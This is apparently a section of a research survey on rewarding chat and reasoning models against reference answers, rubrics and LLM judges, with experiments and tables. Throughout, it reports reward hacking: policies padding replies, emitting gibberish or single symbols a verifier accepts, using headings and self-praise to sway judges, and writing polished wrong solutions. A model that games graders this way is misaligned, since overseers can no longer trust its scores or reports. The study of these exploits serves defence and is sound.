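Training rewarded the companion chatbot Echo-N1 for beating a reference reply, but rewarded the DailyDialog policy for resembling one. A reply that is better for one task can therefore be worse for the other. In one DailyDialog conversation, a speaker's cat has run away and she still hopes it will return. The model trained on log-probabilities replies that it is sorry and adds, "I've got a cat too." A friend might believably say this, and Gandhi and colleagues present it as a success. From a chatbot it would be a lie, and a judge of companionship might reasonably prefer a reply that focuses on the missing cat.

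The rewards also fail in different ways. A similarity reward gives a policy no credit for being kinder or wiser than the person who wrote the reference, and may penalize it. A comparison reward can credit such improvements, but only if the judge favors them. Padding raised the DailyDialog policy's score by covering more possible replies. Under a comparison reward, padding helps only if the judge favors long replies, as the scalar reward model in the Echo-N1 experiments did.

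Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried a reward that lies between the two. Their judge compares the rollout with the real reply, given the user's earlier messages, and rates which one the user wrote on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is a tie and 7 is the highest confidence in the rollout. In early runs, the policy learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so the researchers capped the reward at a score of 5. The policy can still gain by slightly beating the reference, but a wider margin adds nothing. In chat, people picked its replies over the real ones 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the similarity reward. On Reddit, the two rewards did about equally well.

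The DailyDialog and Echo-N1 experiments don't show which kind of reward is safer. Echo-N1 had about ten times as many parameters as the DailyDialog policy, and its judge was trained to assess empathy, while the DailyDialog judge was a small model following a prompt. A fair test would train the same policy twice, with the same judge and references, and change only whether the reward is for resembling the references or beating them.

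## Training on general instructions with reference-based rewards

Before chatbots, researchers trained translation and summarization systems by rewarding outputs that resembled human-written references. As rewards they used the standard automatic scores, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which count the words and short phrases that an output shares with its reference. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews the problems with this approach. Noisy updates made training unstable, and in several studies the outputs got worse. The scores also agreed poorly with human judgments of translations, summaries and answers to questions, so a higher reward didn't reliably mean better text.

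Since 2025, several groups have tried such rewards again on chat models, along with newer ways of using a reference. They mostly train on single-turn instructions, such as a request to explain a concept or draft an email, because a strong model can write references for thousands of these at little cost. These studies now provide the largest body of evidence on using references to train models for open-ended text. Most of the evidence concerns the finished model's quality. Only some experiments show how the policy behaved during training, and very few train the same policy with and without a reference.

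### BLEU on modern chat models

Crude as it is, BLEU discourages padding. For a rollout of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the rollout's $n$-word phrases that also appear in the reference, and the weights $w_n$ are usually equal. BP is a brevity penalty, which cuts the score by 63% if the rollout is half as long as the reference. Extra length also lowers the score, because each phrase in the reference counts only once. If a rollout is twice as long as the reference, at most about half its words can match, so its score can't go much above 0.5.

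Chang and colleagues first tested BLEU as a grader on about 900 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. With five references per prompt, all from strong models, BLEU picked the reply people preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer reply. With a single reference from a half-billion-parameter model, BLEU's agreement was 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer reply.

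They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 instructions, using either BLEU or the reward model as the reward. The references included both human-written and model-written replies. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
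| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model on two of the three models. Random rewards barely changed the 7B Qwen model and made the 3B one worse, so overlap with the reference carried useful information. But training the models to copy the references for the same number of steps beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having good references, and reinforcement learning added little here.

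Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's reply at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's reply in the remaining 47.5%.

These are measurements of final quality, and the 512-token cap on rollouts left little room for length hacking. The 3B model trained on BLEU did develop a minor quirk, opening 51.6% of its replies with "Certainly!", a phrase found in fewer than 1% of the references. The version trained with the reward model opened 70.6% of its replies with "Sure!" Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit from pretraining. One extra word hardly lowers BLEU, so scoring against the references did little to discourage the habit.

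### Why other groups got worse results from overlap

BLEU did much worse when Jiang and colleagues used it as a baseline. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on their benchmarks to only 31.6, compared with 36.3 for SFT and 37.3 for a reward model. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 40.9 to 39.4.

The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. Chang and colleagues trained on the instructions where the untrained model's replies had the lowest BLEU, while Jiang and colleagues picked theirs at random. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 instructions, Chang and colleagues got an average of 45.3 from training on the hardest instructions, 40.7 from random ones and 33.4 from the easiest, slightly below the untrained model's score. When a model's reply already overlaps heavily with the reference, the remaining differences may be mostly in wording.

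The choice of model used to write the references also matters. The same 1,000 hard instructions gave 42.4 with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 34.6 with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was practically no improvement. Gemini is not a weak model, but its references were about four and a half times the length of the replies in the Chatbot Arena test, and a policy limited to 512 tokens may have been unable to match them.

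A reference can also be worse than what the policy already writes. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with references that included casual Reddit answers and replies from an old OpenAI model. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies rated 4 or 5 fell from 53.2% to 40.7% after training with ROUGE-L as the reward, and to 47.9% with BERTScore, which scores similarity in meaning. SFT on the same references reduced the share to 14.1%, which strongly suggests that the references were poor examples.

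Human annotators were less harsh, giving a 4 or 5 to 41.7% of replies from the policy trained on ROUGE-L and 37.8% of those from the untrained model, so the damage is uncertain. The policy doesn't seem to have hacked ROUGE-L, since its reward rose by only 0.05 over the run. GRPO magnifies small differences between rollouts, so it may have reinforced accidental matches in wording throughout training.

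### Keywords in the right order

Jiang and colleagues designed their method, RLVRR, to reward the parts of a reference that matter and ignore the rest. As described earlier, a language model picks out key points and a few keywords for each before training starts. For key point $m$, a program then lists the keywords it finds in the reference, $K_z^m$, and in the rollout, $K_y^m$, keeping their order and any repeats. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of keywords that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. With $M$ key points, the content reward is

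$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z^m),\, \text{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

Suppose a customer complains about a broken kettle, and the reference has one key point with the keywords "apology", "refund" and "five days". A rollout that uses all three in that order scores 3/3. One that mentions the refund before the apology has a common subsequence of two keywords, so it scores 2/3. One that goes through all three in order twice has a common subsequence of three but uses six keywords in total, so it scores 3/6. Plain keyword counting would give all three rollouts full marks.

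The style score comes from small programs that check features such as length and formatting. A language model writes three to six of them for each reference and gives each one a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

The content formula has a gap, because filler that contains no keywords costs nothing. Only a style check on length can catch it.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the common subsequence with plain keyword counting, the average score of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward. The policy had learned to write extremely long replies that covered as many keywords as possible. Using a reference didn't prevent reward hacking here. Both runs had the same references and keywords, so the result depended on the formula that compared each reply with its reference.

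The style checks presumably remained in place, but the penalty for length may have been too small to prevent the padding. Suppose the length check carries 30% of the style score, which is half of the reward. A reply that fails the check loses 0.15, but it gains 0.25 if the extra length raises keyword coverage from half of the list to all of it, so training would favor the longer reply. With the common subsequence, long replies gain less because they tend to repeat keywords.

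How Jiang and colleagues chose keywords mattered less than the formula. Random words from the reference still gave an average of 27.0, about the same as SFT. Using one reference per prompt instead of three lowered the average only to 30.7.

### Against reward models and rubrics

The main comparison measured final quality on five benchmarks, with figures averaged over three runs. Each method used 10,000 training instructions, except for one SFT run that used 100,000. RLPR rewards the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer.

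| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO with RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO with a rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO with keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

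The keyword method scored highest on every model, 2 to 2.5 points above the reward model. For the two Qwen models, roughly three quarters or more of that lead came from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a reply obeys explicit constraints such as a required format. On the three more open-ended benchmarks, the lead was always under two points. A policy trained against small programs that check length and formatting might well get better at obeying such constraints without getting much better at conversation.

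Jiang and colleagues tracked the length of replies during training. With their method, replies grew quickly at first, then became shorter and settled. With the reward model, the policy kept favoring longer replies. They take this as evidence of robustness against reward hacking, and it does show that the policy avoided the most common hack, which is to keep lengthening replies. But the style checks set a target length, so the length stabilized partly because the policy was rewarded for meeting that target. The run was also a single pass through the data, so it doesn't show what would happen with longer training.

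To test whether rewarding a model for matching a reference makes its replies more alike, they sampled five replies to each prompt and measured how much the five overlapped, using a score called Self-BLEU. The overlap was 24.0 with keyword rewards and 23.9 with the reward model, so the references did not noticeably narrow the range of replies. Self-BLEU compares the wording of replies to a single prompt, so it wouldn't reveal a mood or habit that recurs across prompts, like the ominous tone that Damani and colleagues found in one model's stories.

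The method's practical advantages support it more strongly than any single benchmark result. Preparing the extra references, keywords and style checks cost about $21 in GPT-4o-mini fees. Scoring responses with them made each training step 0.7% longer than with random rewards, while using the reward model made it 8.3% longer. The method also combined well with ordinary answer checking. A 3B model trained on half mathematics and half open-ended instructions averaged 51.9 on mathematics tests and 30.7 on the open-ended benchmarks, compared with 50.4 and 28.2 when the reward model graded the open-ended half.

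### A length hack that GPT-4 missed

Li and colleagues saw a similar contrast in length with a different kind of scorer. They trained PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter network, to predict a rating from 1 to 5 from a reference and a reply together. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, once with PrefBERT as the reward and once with a 3-billion-parameter reward model that isn't given a reference.

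The policy trained with the reward model was writing replies of the maximum 1,024 tokens by step 60. Its finished replies averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the policy trained with PrefBERT and 194 for the untrained model.

| Model | Words per reply | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 194 | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| Trained with the reward model | 710 | 71.6% | 31.7% |
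| Trained with PrefBERT | 258 | 70.7% | 51.0% |

GPT-4 rated the two trained policies about equally, but people rated the long-winded one worse than the untrained model. GPT-4's ratings alone would not have revealed the reward hacking. This is a reason to be cautious about most other results on general instructions, which also come from LLM judges, although some of the benchmarks correct for length.

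The human ratings have their own weaknesses. The four annotators had also written the paper. When they ranked the replies instead of rating them, PrefBERT's lead nearly disappeared. Its estimated win rate among seven models was 17.4%, compared with 17.1% for ROUGE-L and 14.8% for the reward model.

Something other than the reference may explain why PrefBERT avoided the length hack. The two scorers also differ in size, design and training data, and Li and colleagues did not train a version of PrefBERT that scores the reply without a reference. Training with PrefBERT also improved the policy using the same references that made the policy much worse under SFT. PrefBERT may have learned the general features of good replies and relied little on the reference. One of those features could be formatting, since 81% of the trained policy's replies used Markdown (symbols for headings, lists and bold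 text), up from 29% before training.

### A model that judges its own replies

Shi and colleagues found that references made their judges more accurate, then tested whether training with these judges also produced better models. They had DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, write references for 60,000 instructions, which cost about $40. They fine-tuned each model on the references, then had it write five replies to each instruction and judge all ten possible pairs using the reference. The replies with the best and worst records formed a pair for DPO.

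For comparison, they also chose DPO pairs in other ways, including having the model judge its own replies in the same way but without a reference. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both have an LLM judge compare the model's replies with GPT-4's, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
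|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judging and a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with a scalar reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

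Showing the judge a reference raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.6 points for Llama and 4.9 for Qwen. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.9 points for Llama and 2.3 for Qwen, though Qwen's gain is within the benchmark's margin of error. This is the best direct evidence that a reference in the judge's prompt leads to a better chat model, because both runs had the same starting point, instructions and judge.

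The references contributed far more through SFT, which raised the AlpacaEval scores by 29 and 34 points. Part of the later gain may also come from further imitation of DeepSeek-V3, which scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval. Even choosing pairs by ROUGE, which measures only word overlap with the reference, improved every score.

Self-judging with a reference did about as well as the scalar reward model, and it doesn't need the preference data that the reward model was trained on. Developers with good references and no preference data would gain the most from self-judging.

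Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. All the AlpacaEval scores were much lower, and including the reference in the judge's prompt added only 1.8 points (44.4 against 42.6). On Arena-Hard it added 16.6 points (58.3 against 41.7), more than three times its effect with the stronger references. It is unclear why a weaker reference would help a judge more, but the run without a reference may have gone badly, since self-judging improved on SFT by only one point in that run, compared with 11.6 points in the DeepSeek experiment.

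The benefit also varied by task. It was substantial for both models in coding and mathematics, but on creative tasks it was considerable for Llama and smaller for Qwen. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well is harder when a task is open-ended, and that Llama managed it because it had more post-training. This explanation is a guess, since only two models were tested, but it fits the earlier finding that references help judges least when a good reply can take many forms.

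The experiment used one round of offline training. The model wrote its five replies before DPO began, and the judge scored nothing the policy wrote afterward. DPO can strengthen a bias already present in the pairs, but the policy cannot try a new exploit during training and be rewarded for it, which would make the exploit more frequent. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about final quality but very little about robustness under long optimization. In Raychev and colleagues' online version of DPO, quality peaked and then fell.

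### Rubrics written from references

A rubric can use the content of a reference without rewarding its wording. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats matching a known answer in mathematics as the simplest case, a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. A longer rubric extends this to replies that can be good or bad in several ways.

With a rubric for the broken kettle complaint, the order of the apology and the refund would no longer matter, and neither would repetition. The judge would also stop penalizing rollouts for lacking accidental features of the reference, such as a joke. However, anything missing from the rubric has no effect on the reward. A judge that reads the reference could penalize a three-page reply because the reference is only three sentences long, but a judge with only the rubric would accept it unless one of the criteria covered length.

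The experiments on general instructions don't settle this debate. Jiang and colleagues included a rubric baseline modeled on *Rubrics as Rewards*, with GPT-4o-mini checking each rollout against a list of criteria. It beat BLEU by 4 to 6 points, roughly matched the reward model and trailed the keyword method by nearly 3 points. But this was a rival group's version of the method with a fairly weak judge. The comparison also measured only final quality, and policies can hack rubrics too.

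Developers can use both rubrics and answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that a rubric can penalize a faulty step that an answer check would miss. It also describes work in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than either alone.

### The same policy with and without a reference

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compares judging with and without the correct answer during reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new replies for the judge. Most of these studies lack that comparison. The tasks were in mathematics, where a reference should be most useful. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge reasoned about each solution before scoring it. The table gives the policy's average score on five competition tests, which was 35.2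 before training. "Hard to check" means that a simple program can't reliably tell whether an answer matches the reference.

| Judge | Training problems | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hard to check | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Hard to check | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Hard to check | 43.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Easy to check | 41.2 | 40.9 |

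Giving the large judges a reference made no visible difference to the policy, although it raised the judges' accuracy on fixed solutions by 16 percentage points for the prompted 32B model and about 10 for the trained one.

One possible reason is that a 32B judge can usually grade a 1.7B model's solutions correctly, and that the judge's remaining mistakes are too random for the policy to exploit. Only the smallest judge seemed to benefit from the reference, and it was grading a policy no more capable than itself. However, differences of a point or two could be chance, since competition tests contain few problems.

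For chat, Aggarwal and colleagues used no prepared references. They trained the same small policy on 1,000 real user prompts and used an untrained copy of it to judge the rollouts. Scoring rollouts one at a time raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 37.5 to 40.1. Comparing each rollout with one chosen at random raised it to 41.0, and comparing every pair raised it to 43.9. Comparison seems to help a judge even without a written reference, but comparing with only one other rollout helped only a little.

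In another experiment in the same paper, Aggarwal and colleagues kept the reference answers fixed and changed the grader. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other complicated expressions, using three different graders to check the model's answers against the references.

| Checker | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Policy's average score after training |
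|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | 6% | 16.3 |
| General-verifier, a 1.5B model trained to compare answers | 83% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 95% | 31.8 |

The policy scored 13.3 before training, so training with general-verifier made it worse, even though every reference was correct. On one competition test, the policy's score fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. General-verifier also did more harm than Math-Verify, which had looked far less accurate. (Math-Verify's 6% is misleadingly low, because the test consisted of cases where it disagreed with a stronger model.) Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the poor result to general-verifier's inaccuracy. In the test, 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and a policy that found such answers during training would have earned full reward for repeating them.

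## Audits of what graders accept after optimization

The reward rises whether a policy improves or finds bad replies that its grader accepts, so it can't show which has happened. Researchers therefore grade the trained policy's replies again with a check that wasn't used in training, and count how often the two verdicts differ.

A grader's error rate before training is a poor substitute for such an audit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders, mostly in mathematics and code, and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one of those studies, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and after training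 the policy solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

### A judge with no reference answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* provides the clearest audit of a judge without a reference. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and judged them itself. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training process had access to the results.

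After two rounds of training, the judge passed 93.8% of the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, averaged over three runs. The policy's accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

There is a limit to how large this gap can get. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes $a(1-m)$ correct answers and $(1-a)f$ wrong ones, so

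$$\text{gap} = \text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

A judge can overstate accuracy only by passing wrong answers, so if the true accuracy is $a$, it can overstate it by at most $1-a$. At the starting accuracy of 0.209, that limit is 0.791. After training, the judge overstated accuracy by 0.735.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
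| Qwen3-4B, answering without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The limit follows from the definitions, so the evidence is how close each policy came to it. The accuracy of 0.2 is artificially low for this model on these problems because the experiment suppressed the policy's reasoning to leave plenty of room for error. The gap was much smaller when the policy could reason first. The judge already overstated accuracy by 0.507 before training, so optimization caused less than a third of the final gap.

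A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed. Training on the judge's approval, by contrast, raised the pass rate by 0.14 without improving accuracy. This is good evidence that a reference answer prevents this kind of reward hacking when grading only requires a program to compare two numbers.

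Using more judges did not solve the problem. Judges built on Llama and Gemma, which had no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers than before. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55% of wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. When the policy's reward required unanimous approval, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The wrong answers that the original judge accepted were shorter after training, because the policy had learned to write neatly laid out solutions with bad arithmetic rather than to pad its answers.

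The outcome also varies by chance. When Gemma 3 12B replaced Qwen as both policy and judge, the false-positive rate rose in three runs and stayed level in two others with the same settings. Comparing a single run with a reference to a single run without one, as in the companion experiments, could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the reference.

### Committing to an answer first

The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if in doubt. It could solve 93% of the problems, but it tended to agree with the answer it was given.

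The false-positive rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write down its own final answer first and accept the policy's only if the two matched, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. A stricter version, which hid the policy's answer from the judge, was also used as a training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented hacking but left the policy's accuracy in mathematics about the same.

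In effect, the judge writes its own reference answer. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, here 0.07. The method therefore needs a judge that can do the task. In a test where judges picked the best of 16 programs, committing first reduced the overstatement from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, it increased the overstatement from 0.588 to 0.637. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o judged worse with its own wrong answers as references than with no references.

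### What a judge of conversation could commit to

This method depends on an exact match, which doesn't work for consoling messages because a judge that accepted only replies matching its own would reject nearly every good one. If the judge instead compares the quality of a reply with that of its own, it is again grading how good the reply looks, which is what the policy learned to exploit.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used judges' own answers as references for tasks including role-play, writing and mathematics. With these references, models that answered well were more reliably good judges, which helps in choosing a judge. But the replies were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy could exploit such a judge. Without their own answers as references, the 11 judges were most lenient on the writing prompts, where an exact match is least possible. They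 accepted 23 to 36 percentage points too many replies to those prompts, compared with 1 to 7 points on school mathematics.

A judge could commit to criteria instead of an answer. In one baseline in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge reads only the prompt and writes four to seven questions to check, then scores two replies against them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) requires the judge to declare weighted criteria before scoring. This should make it harder for a judge to invent reasons to favor a reply after reading it. But it doesn't give the same guarantee as committing to an answer, because many poor replies can meet the same four to seven criteria, whereas a wrong answer rarely matches the judge's own. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* leaves the extension to open-ended replies for future work.

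### Graders that had the correct answer

A judge can be unsafe to train against even when it has the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges comparing replies with a reference could accept replies with no content, and that training the judges on extra examples greatly reduced the problem.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tracked a policy as it learned to exploit a grader that combined a program with a small language model. The program compared the policy's mathematics answers with the correct ones, and the language model rechecked any answer the program rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently graded the policy's replies to 1,000 training questions. Its grades agreed closely with those of human annotators.

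Fine-tuning the small model to grade answers raised its recall of correct answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of training against the fine-tuned model, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, as the policy submitted single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The reward and GPT-4o's grades did not diverge in this way when the less accurate original model was the grader. The resulting policy was also better, with a best average of 57.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 55.6 for the policy trained against the fine-tuned model.

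The original model wasn't robust either. In a separate test, it accepted about a quarter of the deliberately empty replies, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to learn to exploit this.

A third checker, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without written reasoning. When the policy trained against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a checker easier to fool because a misleading reply can influence it. The general-verifier checker scored best overall on fixed answers, although it had made Aggarwal and colleagues' policy worse. It reasons before giving its verdict, and one type of trick fooled it 28.5% of the time.

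Another remedy is to retrain a judge on the tricks that policies have found. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. However, a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### A taste for headings and bullet points

In *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), the policy learned a style that many people would take for a good chatbot answer, which makes it harder to notice than gibberish. Su trained models to answer factual questions from HotpotQA, with GPT-4o as the judge. The judge saw the question, the policy's reply and the correct answer, and followed a long grading prompt that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

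Su trained four models, each with four mixtures of rewards. One of these 16 runs trained a Qwen3-4B policy only on HotpotQA. Starting around step 400, the policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

A later check on 150 SimpleQA questions showed that the policy hadn't learned the answers. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the replies, but only 6.7% of all replies contained the correct answer, and about 85% of the accepted replies lacked it. (Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the accepted replies, but the results table gives it as a share of all replies.) Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted 31% here when the training curve had reached 95%. GPT-4o's grades hardly changed over five repeat runs, so its mistakes were consistent.

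The policy's replies had grown longer, with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of invented background. To test whether layout alone influenced the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat replies from models that hadn't learned to write this way, without changing their answers. The judge's acceptance rate for the untrained model's replies rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. GPT-4o may also have added facts it knew, and Su reports no check for this, so some of the increase may reflect better answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used the same grading prompt in training, also warns that weaker judges may accept very long replies that are wrong.

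Su then switched to a five-line prompt that tells the grader to check only whether the reply means the same as the correct answer, and saw no more hacking in many later runs. Only one of the original 16 runs had shown hacking, so the later runs are weaker evidence than they seem. The change still makes sense, because the old prompt had detailed rules about hedging, typos and incomplete names, which may have given a long reply more ways to pass.

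The judge made factual errors here even though it had the facts it needed to avoid them. A reference evidently prevents such errors only if the judge compares the reply with it, and GPT-4o's layout preferences seem to have interfered with a comparison that a simple text search could make.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

Rubric-based rewards can go wrong because the judge gives credit for a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important, so a poor reply may still meet its criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to check the criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked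 the same replies against the same criteria.

The table shows judge error as the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected. A new credit is a criterion for which the policy has earned credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

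Late in training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. A test before training would have given only a mild warning, since undeserved credits made up 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept improving until the end of training.

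The judges made errors by giving full credit when a reply met only one half of a two-part criterion, treating an implied point as stated, or accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. The panel of three models compared replies from the original model with replies from the policy after medical training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy's reply on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's reply on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.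 Language models usually favor long replies, which makes the panel's preference for the shorter originals more convincing. But each configuration had only one training run.

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded replies for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being accurate or leaving something out. This imbalance probably arose partly because the rubrics came from RubricHub, which generates them from reference answers. It is easier to list what a reference answer contains than everything it sensibly omits.

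Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled replies, and measured how probable those replies were under the policy without the rubric, relative to their probability with it. In every run, this relative probability peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after that.

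### Planting a bias on purpose

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers planted one bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the reply and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and on medical questions, with four features each. Hacking began when the reward pulled away from the clean score and the feature became common among high-scoring replies.

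| Rewarded feature | Onset on general instructions | Onset on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | None seen | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| A fixed layout | Step 301 | None seen |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy learned to exploit a feature sooner if good replies already tended to have it. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a reply praised itself were about half as high for good replies as for bad ones, so the clean score discouraged self-praise. For blessings on medical questions, the odds were roughly equal, and the policy started exploiting blessings almost at once. These are only six runs, but they suggest that a chat policy would easily learn to exploit a judge's bias toward warmth, because good replies to upset users are usually warm.

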